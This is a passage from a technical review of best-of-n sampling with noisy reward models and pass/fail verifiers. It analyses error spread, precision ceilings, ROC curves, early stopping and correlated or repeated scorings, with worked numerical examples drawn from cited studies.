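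When the best answers had the noisiest scores, average quality was highest at 512 candidates, the largest number tried, in all six settings. When the worst answers had the noisiest scores, average quality clearly fell after a peak in four settings. As the correlation rose from 0.5 to 0.8, the peak moved from 4 candidates to 32, and the fall from the peak to n = 512 shrank from 1.939 to 0.600.

In the largest fall, best-of-n ended well below a random draw, which averages 0 on this scale. Even a perfect scorer choosing among four candidates would average only 1.04, so the noisy scorer's picks must have averaged below −0.8 by 512 candidates. The earlier example of a downturn despite 82.8% ranking accuracy occurred at a correlation of 0.8.

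The two settings with the highest correlations had no clear downturn. At a correlation of 0.95, the errors of the worst answers have a standard deviation of about 0.66, so a worst answer needs an error of more than five standard deviations to outscore an exactly scored best answer. At a correlation of 0.5, an error of one standard deviation is enough. The simulations confirm the theorem where its assumptions hold, but they use a large, 7.4-fold difference in spread. For a real scorer with a milder difference, the downturn would come later.

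### Which answers have the noisiest scores?

Poor answers may have noisier scores because there are many more ways to go wrong than to go right, so some poor answers will look unlike anything in the scorer's training data. Pan and colleagues built a reward model that outputs an interval for each answer's reward, designed to widen for answers unlike those in the training data. In their example of the overlong "brief and practical tip", the badly overrated answer is also the unusual one.

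The best answers can be unfamiliar too. A scorer trained mostly on ordinary solutions may be unreliable on an original proof. By the theorem, large errors on such answers do no harm in the limit if they average zero, but at practical values of n they can still do harm by making it harder to tell an excellent answer from a good one. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that the reward's accuracy among high-quality responses governs performance. For best-of-n, this holds only while good answers occupy the top ranks. Once poor answers reach those ranks, errors on the poor answers matter more.

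The spread of the error could also be largest for answers of middling quality, if the scorer easily recognizes both excellent and terrible ones. With enough samples, best-of-n would then select mediocre answers.

Unequal spread alone can't explain every failure. If errors are Gaussian and average zero at every quality level, the better of two answers always has more than an even chance of scoring higher, so best-of-2 beats a random draw. Gui and colleagues found that three reward models did worse than random choice on MBPP+ from the second candidate on, so the average error of these models must have been higher for wrong programs than for correct ones. Another model, Eurus-RM-7B, peaked at two candidates and lost 5.9 percentage points by 32. Noisier scores for wrong programs could produce that pattern.

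The six reward models whose top ranks were worse than average on MBPP+ seem to overrate polished code. Across these models, the highest-scoring wrong programs were about 13% longer than other wrong programs and slightly more likely to have valid syntax and include a description of the function. These comparisons don't establish a cause, but they don't support the idea that unfamiliar answers caused the poor rankings.

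Preference comparisons alone can't determine the size of the spread. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, study reward models that output a mean and a standard deviation for each answer. Doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves all the predicted preferences unchanged. The paper solves this by also asking whether each answer clears a low bar and a high bar. With bars at 0 and 1, an answer that clears them 84% and 50% of the time has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. If it clears the low bar only 69% of the time and the high bar still 50%, the standard deviation is 2.

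The limit of best-of-n depends only on which answers have the widest spread, and the doubling doesn't change that. A more serious problem is that this standard deviation is not the spread of the scorer's error. A developer can measure the spread of the error only on answers of known quality.

### Spread that varies for reasons unrelated to quality

Candidates can differ in how noisy their scores are without differing in average quality. *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (2020) models a decision maker who chooses among candidates from two groups without knowing that one group's quality estimates have higher variance. The same situation arises if half the candidates come from a generator whose outputs are well represented in the scorer's training data and half from one whose outputs are not.

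For example, suppose quality in both halves is normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 in the familiar half and 2 in the unfamiliar half. Answers that score 3 have an average quality of 2.4 if they are familiar but 0.6 if they are unfamiliar. With 50 candidates of each kind, the highest score almost always belongs to an unfamiliar answer, and the winner's average quality is about 1.0. Discarding the unfamiliar half raises that average to 2.0. Shrinking each score according to its own spread and picking the highest does at least as well.

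Azizzadenesheli, Dang and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Selection with Noisy Observations*, show how bad choosing the highest score can be in the worst case. They assume that the chooser knows the spread of each candidate's error but not the distribution of quality. In one example, a few candidates have huge errors and the rest have none. The highest score then usually belongs to one of those few, which is no better on average than a candidate picked at random.

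They also prove that subtracting a fixed multiple of the spread from each score can fail almost as badly. Their own rule picks a random cutoff, keeps only the candidates with spreads below it, and chooses the one with the highest score. If half the candidates have small enough errors, the rule guarantees at least 1/80 of the reward that a perfect scorer would get. This is a worst-case guarantee, so typical results may be much better.

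Yu and colleagues subtract a penalty from each score in best-of-n, based on an uncertainty estimate that should be small for typical answers and large for unusual ones. When spread depends on quality, such a penalty delays the failure but doesn't change the limit, because the s² term stays the same. The delay can still be enough in practice. In the first example of good and poor answers, poor answers took over at errors of about four standard deviations. Subtracting three standard deviations from every score raises that threshold to seven, which only about 1 in 800 billion poor answers would reach.

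### Spread that varies by prompt

If the spread of the error differs between prompts but is constant within each one, choosing the highest score is still the best rule for each prompt, and only the gain from sampling more candidates differs. For example, if two prompts have answers with the same spread of quality but error standard deviations of 0.5 and 2, going from 10 to 100 candidates raises the average quality of the chosen answer by 0.87 on the first and 0.43 on the second.

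A developer with 200 candidates to divide between these prompts should draw about twice as many for the first as for the second. But this raises the average quality of the two winners by only about 0.01 compared with an even split. The difference in spread matters more when a system compares scores across prompts, for example to decide which answers are good enough to show.

Pooling data from many prompts can make spread seem to depend on quality when it doesn't. If hard prompts have both worse answers and noisier scores, poor answers will have noisier scores in the pooled data even if the spread is constant within every prompt. Gaussian errors cause no downturn when the spread is constant within each prompt, so a developer should compare spreads among answers to the same prompt. If spread does depend on quality within prompts, the best n can differ from prompt to prompt, and Gui and colleagues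 note that the average over all prompts may then rise and fall more than once.

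## What changes if answers are simply right or wrong?

Many questions have answers that are either right or wrong, and many verifiers only pass or fail an answer. Such a verifier's error is +1 when a wrong answer passes, −1 when a right answer fails, and 0 otherwise, so it cannot be Gaussian. Both mistakes are common. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that unit tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and check the outputs, can miss edge cases, while verifiers for math benchmarks often reject some valid answers.

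### A verifier that sometimes gives the wrong verdict

Two numbers describe a pass/fail verifier. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of right answers that pass, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers that pass. Suppose the TPR is 0.9, the FPR is 0.1 and the base rate p is 0.2. Of 100 answers, 18 of the 20 right ones pass and 8 of the 80 wrong ones pass, so 69% of the 26 passing answers are right.

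If best-of-n breaks ties at random, it returns a random passing answer whenever at least one candidate passes. More candidates make a pass more likely, but they don't change the mix of right and wrong among the answers that pass. As n grows, accuracy therefore approaches

p·TPR / (p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR)

This is the verifier's precision, the share of passing answers that are right.

| Candidates (n) | Chance that at least one passes | Accuracy |
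|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| 8 | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.69 |

A pass multiplies the odds that an answer is right by TPR/FPR. Here that ratio is 9, which turns odds of 1 to 4 into 9 to 4. False positives limit the accuracy ceiling much more than false negatives do. Raising the TPR to 1 lifts the ceiling only from 0.69 to 0.71, while halving the FPR lifts it to 0.82. Halving both the TPR and the FPR leaves the ceiling at 0.69, but accuracy approaches it more slowly, reaching 0.51 instead of 0.63 at eight candidates.

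*T1* (2025) considers a generator that is right half the time and a verifier that accepts most right answers and rejects most wrong ones. It proves that rejecting more of the wrong answers makes best-of-n more accurate for every n ≥ 2.

### Can a weak generator catch up by sampling more?

The ceiling also depends on the generator. With the same verifier, it is 0.90 for a generator that is right half the time but only 0.16 for one that is right 2% of the time. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, asked whether weak models could match strong ones by sampling until an answer passes. (Huang and colleagues cite the paper under its earlier title, *Inference Scaling fLaws*.)

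Stroebl and colleagues used two benchmarks of programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP, with the ordinary unit tests as the verifier. They then used extended versions of the benchmarks, with many more hidden tests, to determine whether a program was correct. One faulty program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list but also converted decimals to integers. It passed the ordinary tests because they contained only integers.

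Among programs that passed the tests, those from weaker models were more often wrong, and the error rate fell close to linearly with a model's single-sample accuracy across model families. Even with unlimited samples, a model's accuracy can rise only to the share of its passing programs that are correct. In many cases this share was below the single-sample accuracy of GPT-4o, the strong model in the comparison, so the weaker model could not match GPT-4o with any number of samples as long as the same tests chose the program.

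Stroebl and colleagues speculate that weaker models understand the tasks less well and write fragile programs that exploit gaps in the tests. The ceiling formula predicts part of the pattern without that explanation. Even if wrong programs from every model passed equally often, a weaker model would have lower precision, because it writes more wrong programs for each right one.

They also counted the harm done by faulty programs. A correct program earned 1, a faulty one that passed incurred a fixed penalty, and finding no passing program earned 0. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was at most five for each of the four models they plotted. With a high enough penalty, it was zero.

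These optimal numbers of attempts are small because they are averages over problems of different difficulty. On a single problem, a passing program has the same expected value whether it appears on the first attempt or the fiftieth, so it is best either to keep trying indefinitely or not to start. With a penalty of 4 for a wrong program, trying is worthwhile only if precision exceeds 0.8. Suppose that all right programs and 10% of wrong ones pass, and that a model's programs are right 80% of the time on half the problems and 5% of the time on the other half. The average reward is then about 0.20 with one attempt, 0.12 with two and −0.09 with four. Extra attempts add little on the easy problems, most of which already have a passing program, but keep adding faulty programs on the hard ones.

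The ceiling applies to any task where wrong answers can pass. A proof checker that never accepts a false proof has no such ceiling, and its false negatives only make the search longer. The measured sizes apply more narrowly, because they come from human-written tests that Stroebl and colleagues treat as having no false negatives, and from models released in 2024 or earlier, such as Llama 3.1 and Code Llama. In practice, developers often have to generate tests automatically, and those tests may also reject correct programs.

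### From verdicts to scores: the ROC curve

A verifier that outputs a score can act as many pass/fail verifiers, one for each cutoff. Lowering the cutoff lets more right answers pass, but also more wrong ones. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true-positive rate T against the false-positive rate F for every cutoff. It starts at the origin, where nothing passes, and ends at (1, 1), where everything does.

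The slope of the ROC curve at a given score shows how likely answers with that score are to be right. Between two nearby cutoffs, right answers make up a share p·dT of all answers and wrong ones a share (1 − p)·dF. The odds that an answer there is right are therefore the base odds, p/(1 − p), times the slope dT/dF. This makes the ROC curve another form of the calibration curve. If the ROC curve is concave (its slope never increases from left to right), the calibration curve never falls and there is no downturn.

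Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, prove that the base rate and the ROC curve determine the accuracy of best-of-n on a prompt at every n:

accuracy = 1 − (1 − p)·n·∫₀¹ [(1 − p)(1 − F) + p(1 − T(F))]ⁿ⁻¹ dF

The part after the minus sign is the probability that a wrong answer wins. Each of the n candidates is wrong with probability 1 − p. If a share F of wrong answers would outscore a given wrong candidate, the expression in square brackets is the probability that another candidate scores lower than it. The wrong candidate wins only if all n − 1 others score lower. For a perfect scorer, the formula reduces to 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, the probability that at least one candidate is right.

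Different parts of the curve matter at different values of n. The gain from a second candidate is

p(1 − p)(2A − 1)

where A is the area under the whole curve, which equals the chance that a random right answer outscores a random wrong one. Pairwise accuracy is therefore all that matters at n = 2. At very large n, only the slope at the origin matters. If that slope is k, accuracy approaches

k·p / (k·p + 1 − p)

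For a pass/fail verifier, the ROC curve is two straight lines that meet at (FPR, TPR). Its slope at the origin is TPR/FPR, and accuracy again approaches the verifier's precision as n grows. If a scorer gives ratings from 0 to 10, the limit is the precision of the answers rated 10. Accuracy also plateaus under Laplace errors, where the slope at the origin is e^(1/b). Accuracy approaches 1 if the slope is infinite, or if some right answers outscore every wrong one.

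### Why results at small n don't predict results at large n

Early gains and the eventual limit depend on different parts of the curve, so neither determines the other. A flaw confined to the very top ranks barely affects best-of-n until n is large. Dorner and colleagues prove that if a scorer's accuracy approaches a limit below 1, ranking a few wrong answers above every right one can lower that limit to zero while barely changing accuracy up to any chosen n. They also prove that ranking a few right answers above every wrong one can raise the limit to 1, with an equally small change in accuracy up to that n.

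A developer who knows that the ROC curve is concave can treat accuracy at small n as a lower bound on accuracy at large n. Dorner and colleagues prove that, even then, early results give no useful upper bound. Their proof limits what early data can rule out, but it doesn't show how often accuracy with real scorers departs from its early trend.

They tested the theory on GSM8K's grade-school problems and MATH500's harder ones, using Qwen3 and Llama models as both generators and verifiers. Each verifier reasoned about an answer and then rated it from 0 to 10. In most tests, the score was the average of five such ratings. For a few questions, they sampled 1,000 answers, estimated the ROC curve and compared the predicted accuracies with simulated ones. The predictions were very accurate, but the curve and the simulation used the same 1,000 answers. The match is therefore stronger evidence that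 the formula is correct than that an ROC curve from one sample predicts results on another.

In the tests, some differences between verifiers also appeared only with larger samples. On one GSM8K question, best-of-n was almost equally accurate with several verifiers up to three candidates, but its accuracy depended on the verifier beyond that. On the full GSM8K test set, verifiers with 4 and 32 billion parameters did equally well with few samples, but a clear gap appeared with more.

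### Stopping at the first good answer

Rejection sampling draws answers one at a time and returns the first whose score passes a cutoff. Its accuracy is the precision at that cutoff, and the average number of samples it needs is 1 divided by the share of answers that pass. With the pass/fail verifier from the first example, it reaches the ceiling of 0.69 with an average of 3.8 samples, while best-of-4 reaches 0.49. Best-of-n draws a fixed number of candidates, even if an early one passes or none does, whereas rejection sampling stops at the first pass, however many samples that takes.

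Dorner and colleagues prove that if the ROC curve is concave, rejection sampling is at least as accurate as best-of-n for the same average number of samples. They added the concavity condition to the paper's abstract in August 2026. Both methods approach the same limit as the number of samples grows, so rejection sampling doesn't raise the ceiling on accuracy. It is also harder to run in parallel, and the compute it uses varies from prompt to prompt.

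On the full GSM8K and MATH500 test sets, rejection sampling stopped after 25 attempts, and a missing answer counted as wrong. It still did better than best-of-n with the same average number of samples, but best-of-n caught up at larger n.

The limit may also matter for reinforcement learning. Suppose the reward is 1 for answers above a cutoff and 0 for the rest, and training uses the KL penalty described earlier. The best policy multiplies the probability of every passing answer by the same factor, and this factor grows as the penalty weakens. As the penalty goes to zero, the policy produces only passing answers, in the same proportions as rejection sampling. Its accuracy is then the original generator's precision at that cutoff. Real training may not reach this ideal policy.

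### A contest between right and wrong answers

The limit depends on which answers have the highest scores. Yano and colleagues treat best-of-n as a comparison between the highest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one, and work out the case where both groups have Gaussian scores. Scores for right answers have mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and those for wrong answers have mean μ_w and standard deviation σ_w.

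A second candidate helps if right answers have the higher mean score. At large n, selection favors whichever group's scores have the wider spread, as explained earlier. Combining these two comparisons gives four patterns. The last column shows how often each pattern's conditions held for individual problems in tests on real reward models.

| Higher mean | Wider spread | Accuracy as n grows | Share of problems |
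|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | Right answers | Rises toward 1 | 18% |
| Right answers | Wrong answers | Rises, then falls toward 0 | 71% |
| Wrong answers | Right answers | Falls, then rises toward 1 | 1% |
| Wrong answers | Wrong answers | Falls toward 0 | 10% |

If the spreads are equal and right answers have the higher mean, accuracy also approaches 1, but very slowly. Let d be the difference in means divided by the common standard deviation. For large n, the probability of returning a wrong answer is roughly

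((1 − p)/p) · e^(−d²/2 − d·√(2 ln n))

which shrinks more slowly than any negative power of n. In the earlier comparison of error distributions, where p was 0.2 and d was 1, the Gaussian scorer still returned a wrong answer 7% of the time at n = 10,000. Getting below 1% would take more than 100 million candidates. A perfect scorer needs 21. The formula describes the rate better than the exact values, and at n = 10,000 it gives about half the true error.

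If right answers have the wider spread, the error falls faster, roughly like n^(1 − r²), where r is σ_c/σ_w.

### When do wrong answers catch up?

When right answers have the higher mean but wrong answers have the wider spread, the top wrong score eventually overtakes the top right score. Yano and colleagues estimate when this happens by using μ + σ·√(2 ln n) as the top score of each group. Setting the two top scores equal gives

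n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²))

For example, let the means differ by 1, with σ_c = 0.8 and σ_w = 1.2. Then n* is e^3.125, or about 23. Direct calculation with a base rate of 0.2 gives these accuracies:

| Candidates (n) | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 0.37 |
| 23 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 0.27 |
| 1,000 | 0.12 |

Accuracy peaks near 10 candidates, well before n*, which is why Yano and colleagues call n* a crossover scale. The highest-scoring right and wrong answers have roughly equal scores at n*, but extra candidates start to lower accuracy earlier, while the right answers' lead is still shrinking. In this example, answers that score 1.8 above the wrong answers' mean are the most likely to be right, so adding candidates lowers accuracy once the winning score usually exceeds that level.

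The formula for n* also ignores the base rate, which affects the best n. With a base rate of 0.5, the peak comes at 7 or 8 candidates. In synthetic tests by Yano and colleagues, n* agreed well with the best n. In the example above, n* is more than twice the best n, but the curve is so flat near its peak that using 23 candidates instead of 10 loses only two percentage points.

Small changes in spread have a much larger effect. If σ_w is 1.0 instead of 1.2, n* rises from 23 to about 270,000.

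### Scores from real reward models

To test the theory on real scores, Yano and colleagues used an existing collection with 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 problem-generator pairs. The problems covered mathematics, formal proofs and programming. Six reward models scored the answers, and the researchers simulated best-of-n by drawing repeatedly from each set of 10,000.

The researchers compared the scores that six reward models gave to right and wrong answers on three combinations of benchmark and generator. Right answers had the higher mean score in all 18 cases, and wrong answers had the larger variance in 16. The researchers suggest that downturns may therefore be frequent in practice.

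The accuracy figures support a more cautious reading, because average accuracy over all problems kept rising up to 8,192 candidates, the largest number listed, for the four reward models with full tables. One likely reason is that n* is often very large. Calculated from the average means and variances on GSM8K, n* is about 22 for the reward model RAMO but about 280 for the smallest Skywork model. It is about 10⁴⁴ for another Skywork model scoring a weak generator's answers to competition problems. These averages hide differences between problems, but they show how widely n* can vary even when wrong answers always have the wider spread.

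The scores also weren't exactly Gaussian. For the smallest Skywork model on the competition problems, the scores of right answers passed a normality test on 45% of problems, and those of wrong answers passed on 23%. On GSM8K, wrong answers had a longer tail of low scores than of high scores under all six reward models. Answers with very low scores increase the variance but are never selected, so a Gaussian with the same mean and variance can overstate the chance that a wrong answer gets the top score.

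### Stopping early without labels

A developer usually doesn't know which candidates are right, so they can't calculate n* directly. Yano and colleagues propose estimating it from the scores alone. Their method fits a mixture of two Gaussians to the scores seen so far and treats the cluster with the higher mean as the right answers. If the lower cluster has the wider spread, the method estimates n* from the two clusters. Sampling stops once the number of candidates reaches that estimate, but never before 32 candidates, and the method returns the highest-scoring answer.

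The table compares this rule with drawing all 8,192 candidates. "Declining problems" are those where the researchers found that more candidates eventually lowered accuracy.

| Reward model | All problems, no stopping | All problems, early stopping | Declining problems, no stopping | Declining problems, early stopping | Samples saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.7 billion parameters | 37.3% | 37.3% | 3.7% | 7.9% | 28% |
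| Skywork, 4 billion | 37.5% | 37.6% | 17.9% | 20.0% | 21% |
| Skywork, 8 billion | 39.5% | 39.4% | 4.9% | 8.6% | 28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 34.3% | 35.0% | 5.7% | 11.6% | 32% |

For the three Skywork models, the rule mainly saves computation. With the smallest one, simply halving n to 4,096 would lower accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. The rule helps the Llama model more, giving higher accuracy than sampling either 4,096 or 8,192 candidates. On declining problems, it recovers only part of the lost accuracy. With the smallest Skywork model, accuracy on these problems was 16% at 256 candidates, about twice what the rule achieved with a limit of 8,192. At equal computing budgets, the rule performed about as well as or better than five variants of an earlier stopping method.

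The rule relies on the higher-scoring cluster containing the right answers. If wrong answers have the higher mean and the narrower spread, accuracy falls before it recovers, and the rule may stop too early to see the recovery. Using the true labels, Yano and colleagues found these conditions on only 1.4% of problems. Requiring the means to differ by at least 1 reduced this to 0.4%, while 57% of problems still met the conditions under which stopping should eventually help.

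These figures show that right answers usually score higher on average, but not that the two fitted clusters correspond to right and wrong answers. The clusters might separate long answers from short ones, or two different methods of solving the problem. Early estimates are also noisy. With a base rate of 0.2, a sample of 32 contains only about six right answers, so the estimated standard deviation of their scores has a typical error of about 30%. Because n* depends exponentially on the difference between the spreads, an error of that size can change it greatly.

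## What changes if errors are shared between candidates or repeated scorings?

Shared errors can make best-of-n work better or worse than the total size of the errors suggests. If a scorer overrates every answer to a prompt by the same amount, the ranking stays the same and the error does no harm. If it overrates only the answers that reach a particular wrong conclusion, drawing more candidates won't remove the error. When a system scores each answer several times or with several scorers, averaging reduces only the part of the error that differs between scorings.

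### Errors common to every candidate

Suppose that, across prompts, the errors of any two candidates for the same prompt have a correlation of r. Each error then consists of a common part with variance r·σ_ε² and an individual part with variance (1 − r)·σ_ε². The common part appears in every candidate's score, so it cancels when best-of-n compares them. Only the individual part counts as noise, and the formula for ρ becomes

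ρ = σ_R / √(σ_R² + (1 − r)·σ_ε²)

If σ_R and σ_ε are both 1, a correlation of 0.5 between candidates' errors raises ρ from 0.71 to 0.82. The gain from 100 candidates is then 2.05, whereas calculating it from the total error alone would give 1.77.

Reward models can easily have large errors shared by all of a prompt's candidates, because training leaves each prompt's offset undetermined. These offsets affect any rule that uses the score itself. Suppose the winners for two prompts both have quality 2, but the scorer adds 1 to every score on the first prompt and subtracts 1 on the second. A system that shows only answers scoring above 2 would show the first winner and hide the second. Rejection sampling with the same cutoff would stop too early on the first prompt and too late on the second. Subtracting each prompt's average score removes the offset, but it also removes any real difference in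 average quality between the prompts.

### Errors shared by candidates with the same answer

Many sampled solutions to a math problem reach the same final answer, and a scorer may misjudge all of them in the same way. This error cancels in a comparison between two of those solutions, but not in a comparison between one of them and a solution with a different answer.

In the earlier comparison of error distributions, 20% of answers were right, and accuracy rose to 0.93 at 10,000 candidates when errors were Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1. Accuracy levels off much sooner if each problem has one right and four wrong final answers, all equally common, and the error depends only on the final answer. The highest-scoring final answer on each problem is then selected whenever it appears among the candidates. By 30 candidates, all five have almost certainly appeared, and average accuracy over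 many problems stays at 0.49 from then on. If only half the error variance is shared in this way, the limit is 0.63.

Shared errors can also help when right answers are rare. *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi, 2025) gives an example in which Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote 200 solutions to a competition problem and then judged them itself. The solutions reached 15 different final answers, and only one solution was right. The most common wrong answer appeared 124 times, so a majority vote would have chosen it, but it scored only 0.36. The right solution scored 0.98, and the best-scoring wrong answer scored 0.76.

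The 199 wrong solutions have 199 chances of a lucky score if their errors are independent, but only 14, one for each wrong answer, if the errors depend only on the final answer. If the errors are Gaussian and right solutions score three standard deviations of error higher on average, a single right solution gets the highest score 60% of the time with independent errors and 87% of the time with shared errors.

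Real scoring errors are probably only partly shared among solutions with the same answer. Zhao and colleagues looked at problems where at least one candidate was correct and found that accuracy rose as they drew more candidates, with the number of scorings per candidate fixed at 50. They attribute this to a larger pool being more likely to contain a well-written correct solution, which is easier to verify. If all correct solutions to a problem had the same scoring error, drawing more of them would not help in this way.

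### Measuring correlation within a group

To measure how strongly a verifier's errors cluster, Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, used 24,998 groups of eight answers to the same math problem, written by a model with 1.5 billion parameters. (GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that compares each answer with the average of its group.) The pooled correlation between errors in a group was 0.530. Averaging k equally correlated errors reduces noise as much as averaging

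k / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

independent ones. For eight answers, this effective sample size is 1.70.

The correlation varied with the form of the answer, from about zero for answers with units to 0.47 for fractions and 0.69 for square roots. The verifiers used rules to compare an answer with a reference, so these correlations may not hold for learned scorers.

Pooling problems of different difficulty also inflates the correlation, as Xin acknowledges. For example, if a verifier's errors on each problem are independent, but it errs 5% of the time on half the problems and 75% of the time on the other half, the pooled correlation is still 0.51. The calculation also did not use the human correctness labels that Xin collected for 5,556 answers, so it may not cleanly separate mistaken verdicts from wrong answers.

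An effective sample size of 1.70 describes how well eight errors average out, which matters for the group average in GRPO. It does not mean that best-of-8 is equivalent to sampling only 1.70 candidates, because best-of-n compares candidates instead of averaging them, and a shift common to all their scores would cancel. But wrong pass/fail verdicts don't always shift every score equally. If a verifier rejects every right answer because of its format, and correctly rejects the wrong answers too, the scores no longer distinguish the two.

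### Scoring the same answer several times

If a scorer's persistent error has variance σ_p² and its fresh error, which changes from run to run, has variance σ_f², the average of k scorings has an error variance of

σ_p² + σ_f²/k

Let σ_R² = 1 and σ_p² = σ_f² = 0.5. Then ρ rises from 0.71 with one scoring to 0.78 with four, but it cannot exceed 0.82 however many scorings are averaged. For any fixed number of candidates, averaging can therefore raise the gain by at most about 15% over a single scoring.

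A developer with a limited budget has to choose between more candidates and more scorings of each. The table compares two cases. In the first, generation uses none of the budget, which covers 100 scorings. In the second, generating a candidate uses as much of the budget as 10 scorings, and the total budget equals 1,100 scorings.

| Scorings per candidate | ρ | Candidates, free generation | Gain | Candidates, costly generation | Gain |
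|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 100 | 1.77 | 100 | 1.77 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 50 | 1.70 | 91 | 1.87 |
| 4 | 0.78 | 25 | 1.54 | 78 | 1.90 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 10 | 1.24 | 55 | 1.84 |

When generating candidates takes no compute, scoring each of 100 candidates once is best. When generation takes a lot of compute, about four scorings per candidate is best. Repeated scoring is also better at larger budgets, because each doubling of the number of candidates adds less to the gain than the one before. With 10,000 scorings and no compute needed for generation, scoring 5,000 candidates twice gives a gain of 2.78, compared with 2.72 for scoring 10,000 candidates once.

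A system can do better by spending its extra scorings on the leading candidates. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a tournament in which a language model compares two candidates at a time. In the first round, each candidate appears in two comparisons, once in each position, which tends to cancel any preference the model has for one position. The model then compares the first-round leaders with all the other candidates. With 20 candidates and three leaders, this takes 74 comparisons instead of the 190 needed to compare every pair.

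Rescoring the winner also gives a less inflated score. In the worked example with 100 candidates and one scoring each, the winner scores 3.55 on average but has an average quality of 1.77. A new scoring averages 2.66, because it removes the lucky fresh error but keeps the persistent error. Scores are inflated in the same way when a search stores the score of its best candidate so far and compares new candidates with it. *Verifier Noise Is a Temperature* (Li, 2026) reports an exploratory program-search run in which stored scores overstated true quality by up to three times the improvement that came from scoring on more test cases.

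### How much does repeated scoring help in practice?

Kwok and colleagues measured how often Gemini 2.5 Flash scored a successful attempt above a failed one on Terminal-Bench V2, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Accuracy was 74.7% with one scoring and 77.5% with the average of 16. If the gaps between the scores are normally distributed, these figures imply that about three quarters of the variance in the gap from a single scoring persists when scoring is repeated. Averaging more scorings would then raise accuracy to at most about 77.7%. This estimate is rough because some of the persistent variance comes from real differences between the attempts, and the measurements used only 200 attempts.

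Finer scores helped by a similar amount. A language-model judge usually outputs only its most likely rating, which discards the probabilities it assigned to the others. Kwok and colleagues instead average all possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities. As they increased the number of rating levels to 20, accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.5%.

In one example, both attempts produced a faster database query, but only one had properly checked that its query gave the same results as the original. Over 100 runs, an ordinary judge with a five-point scale preferred the correct attempt 12 times and tied 88 times. Breaking the ties at random would make it right 56% of the time. Averaging over the same five ratings raised this to 69%, and using 20 rating levels raised it to 77%. Averaging many runs would make the verifier choose correctly almost every time on this pair, but wrongly almost every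 time on a pair where the persistent error favors the failed attempt.

Asking about different aspects of an attempt can also reduce some persistent errors. Accuracy was between 75.2% and 76.4% when each of three criteria was used alone (whether the attempt met the requirements, produced the right output and avoided errors), and 78.3% when they were combined.

Zhao and colleagues varied the number of candidates and the number of scorings per candidate together, up to 200 candidates and 50 scorings of each. On four sets of math and reasoning problems, the largest gains came from increasing both. With 200 candidates, the full method solved 8 of 15 problems from a mathematics competition, compared with 4 for a majority vote and 1 for a single answer. These results come from one run on very few problems.

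Lee, Ma and colleagues (2026), by contrast, argue in *FUSE* that repeated scoring is redundant because it leaves a verifier's balanced accuracy unchanged. Balanced accuracy is the average of the verifier's success rates on right and wrong answers, or of their mean scores if the verifier gives numbers. Averaging repeated scores doesn't change those means, but it narrows the spread around them, which can improve the ranking. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that balanced accuracy doesn't determine selection accuracy. The disagreement is therefore about the size of the fresh error. If a strong verifier gives nearly the same score every time, as some do, averaging removes little error.

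### Requiring several passes

With a pass/fail verifier, a system can require an answer to pass several times. Suppose half of all answers are right, and each check passes every right answer and 30% of wrong ones. If the verdicts were independent, 99.8% of the answers that passed five times would be right.

Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, shows what happens when some wrong answers are more likely to pass than others. Let α be the chance that a particular wrong answer passes, and let p be the base rate. The share of right answers among those that pass k times is

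p / (p + (1 − p)·E[αᵏ])

where E averages over wrong answers. The verifier quickly removes wrong answers with a low α, so the survivors are mostly those that it tends to accept. Each further pass therefore provides less evidence than the one before. The table shows Han's calculations for a correlation of 0.3 between two verdicts on the same wrong answer. In the last column, right answers also differ in how often they pass, with an average of 67%.

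| Passes required | Independent verdicts, right answers always pass | Correlated verdicts, right answers always pass | Correlated verdicts, right answers sometimes fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.9% | 76.9% | 69.0% |
| 2 | 91.7% | 86.7% | 75.1% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 95.3% | 78.7% |
| 10 | 99.9994% | 98.2% | 75.1% |

In the last column, requiring more passes eventually lowers accuracy, which drops to 62% at 20 passes. Few right answers in this example pass almost every time, so long runs of verdicts eliminate them faster than they eliminate the most convincing wrong answers. Best-of-n has the same problem at large n if it ranks candidates by how many of k verdicts they pass, because the winner will then almost always have passed all k.

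If the base rate of correct answers is p and the verifier always accepts a share b of wrong answers, accuracy cannot exceed p / (p + (1 − p)·b), however many passes the system requires. With p = 0.5 and b = 0.1, this ceiling is 91%.

A developer can estimate the correlation from two verdicts on each of many wrong answers. These answers should come from the generator the system will use. The accuracy ceiling is much harder to estimate. In Han's simulations, five verdicts per answer were barely enough to distinguish wrong answers that always pass from ones that pass 97% of the time, although the first kind limits accuracy to 91% and the second imposes no limit. Han tested the theory only on synthetic data.

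### Panels of different scorers

Using several models can reduce errors that persist when one model scores repeatedly. If k scorers have errors of equal variance σ² and a correlation of c between each pair, their average has an error variance of

σ²·(c + (1 − c)/k)

This is the formula for repeated scoring, with c·σ² as the persistent part, so a panel helps to the extent that its members make different mistakes.

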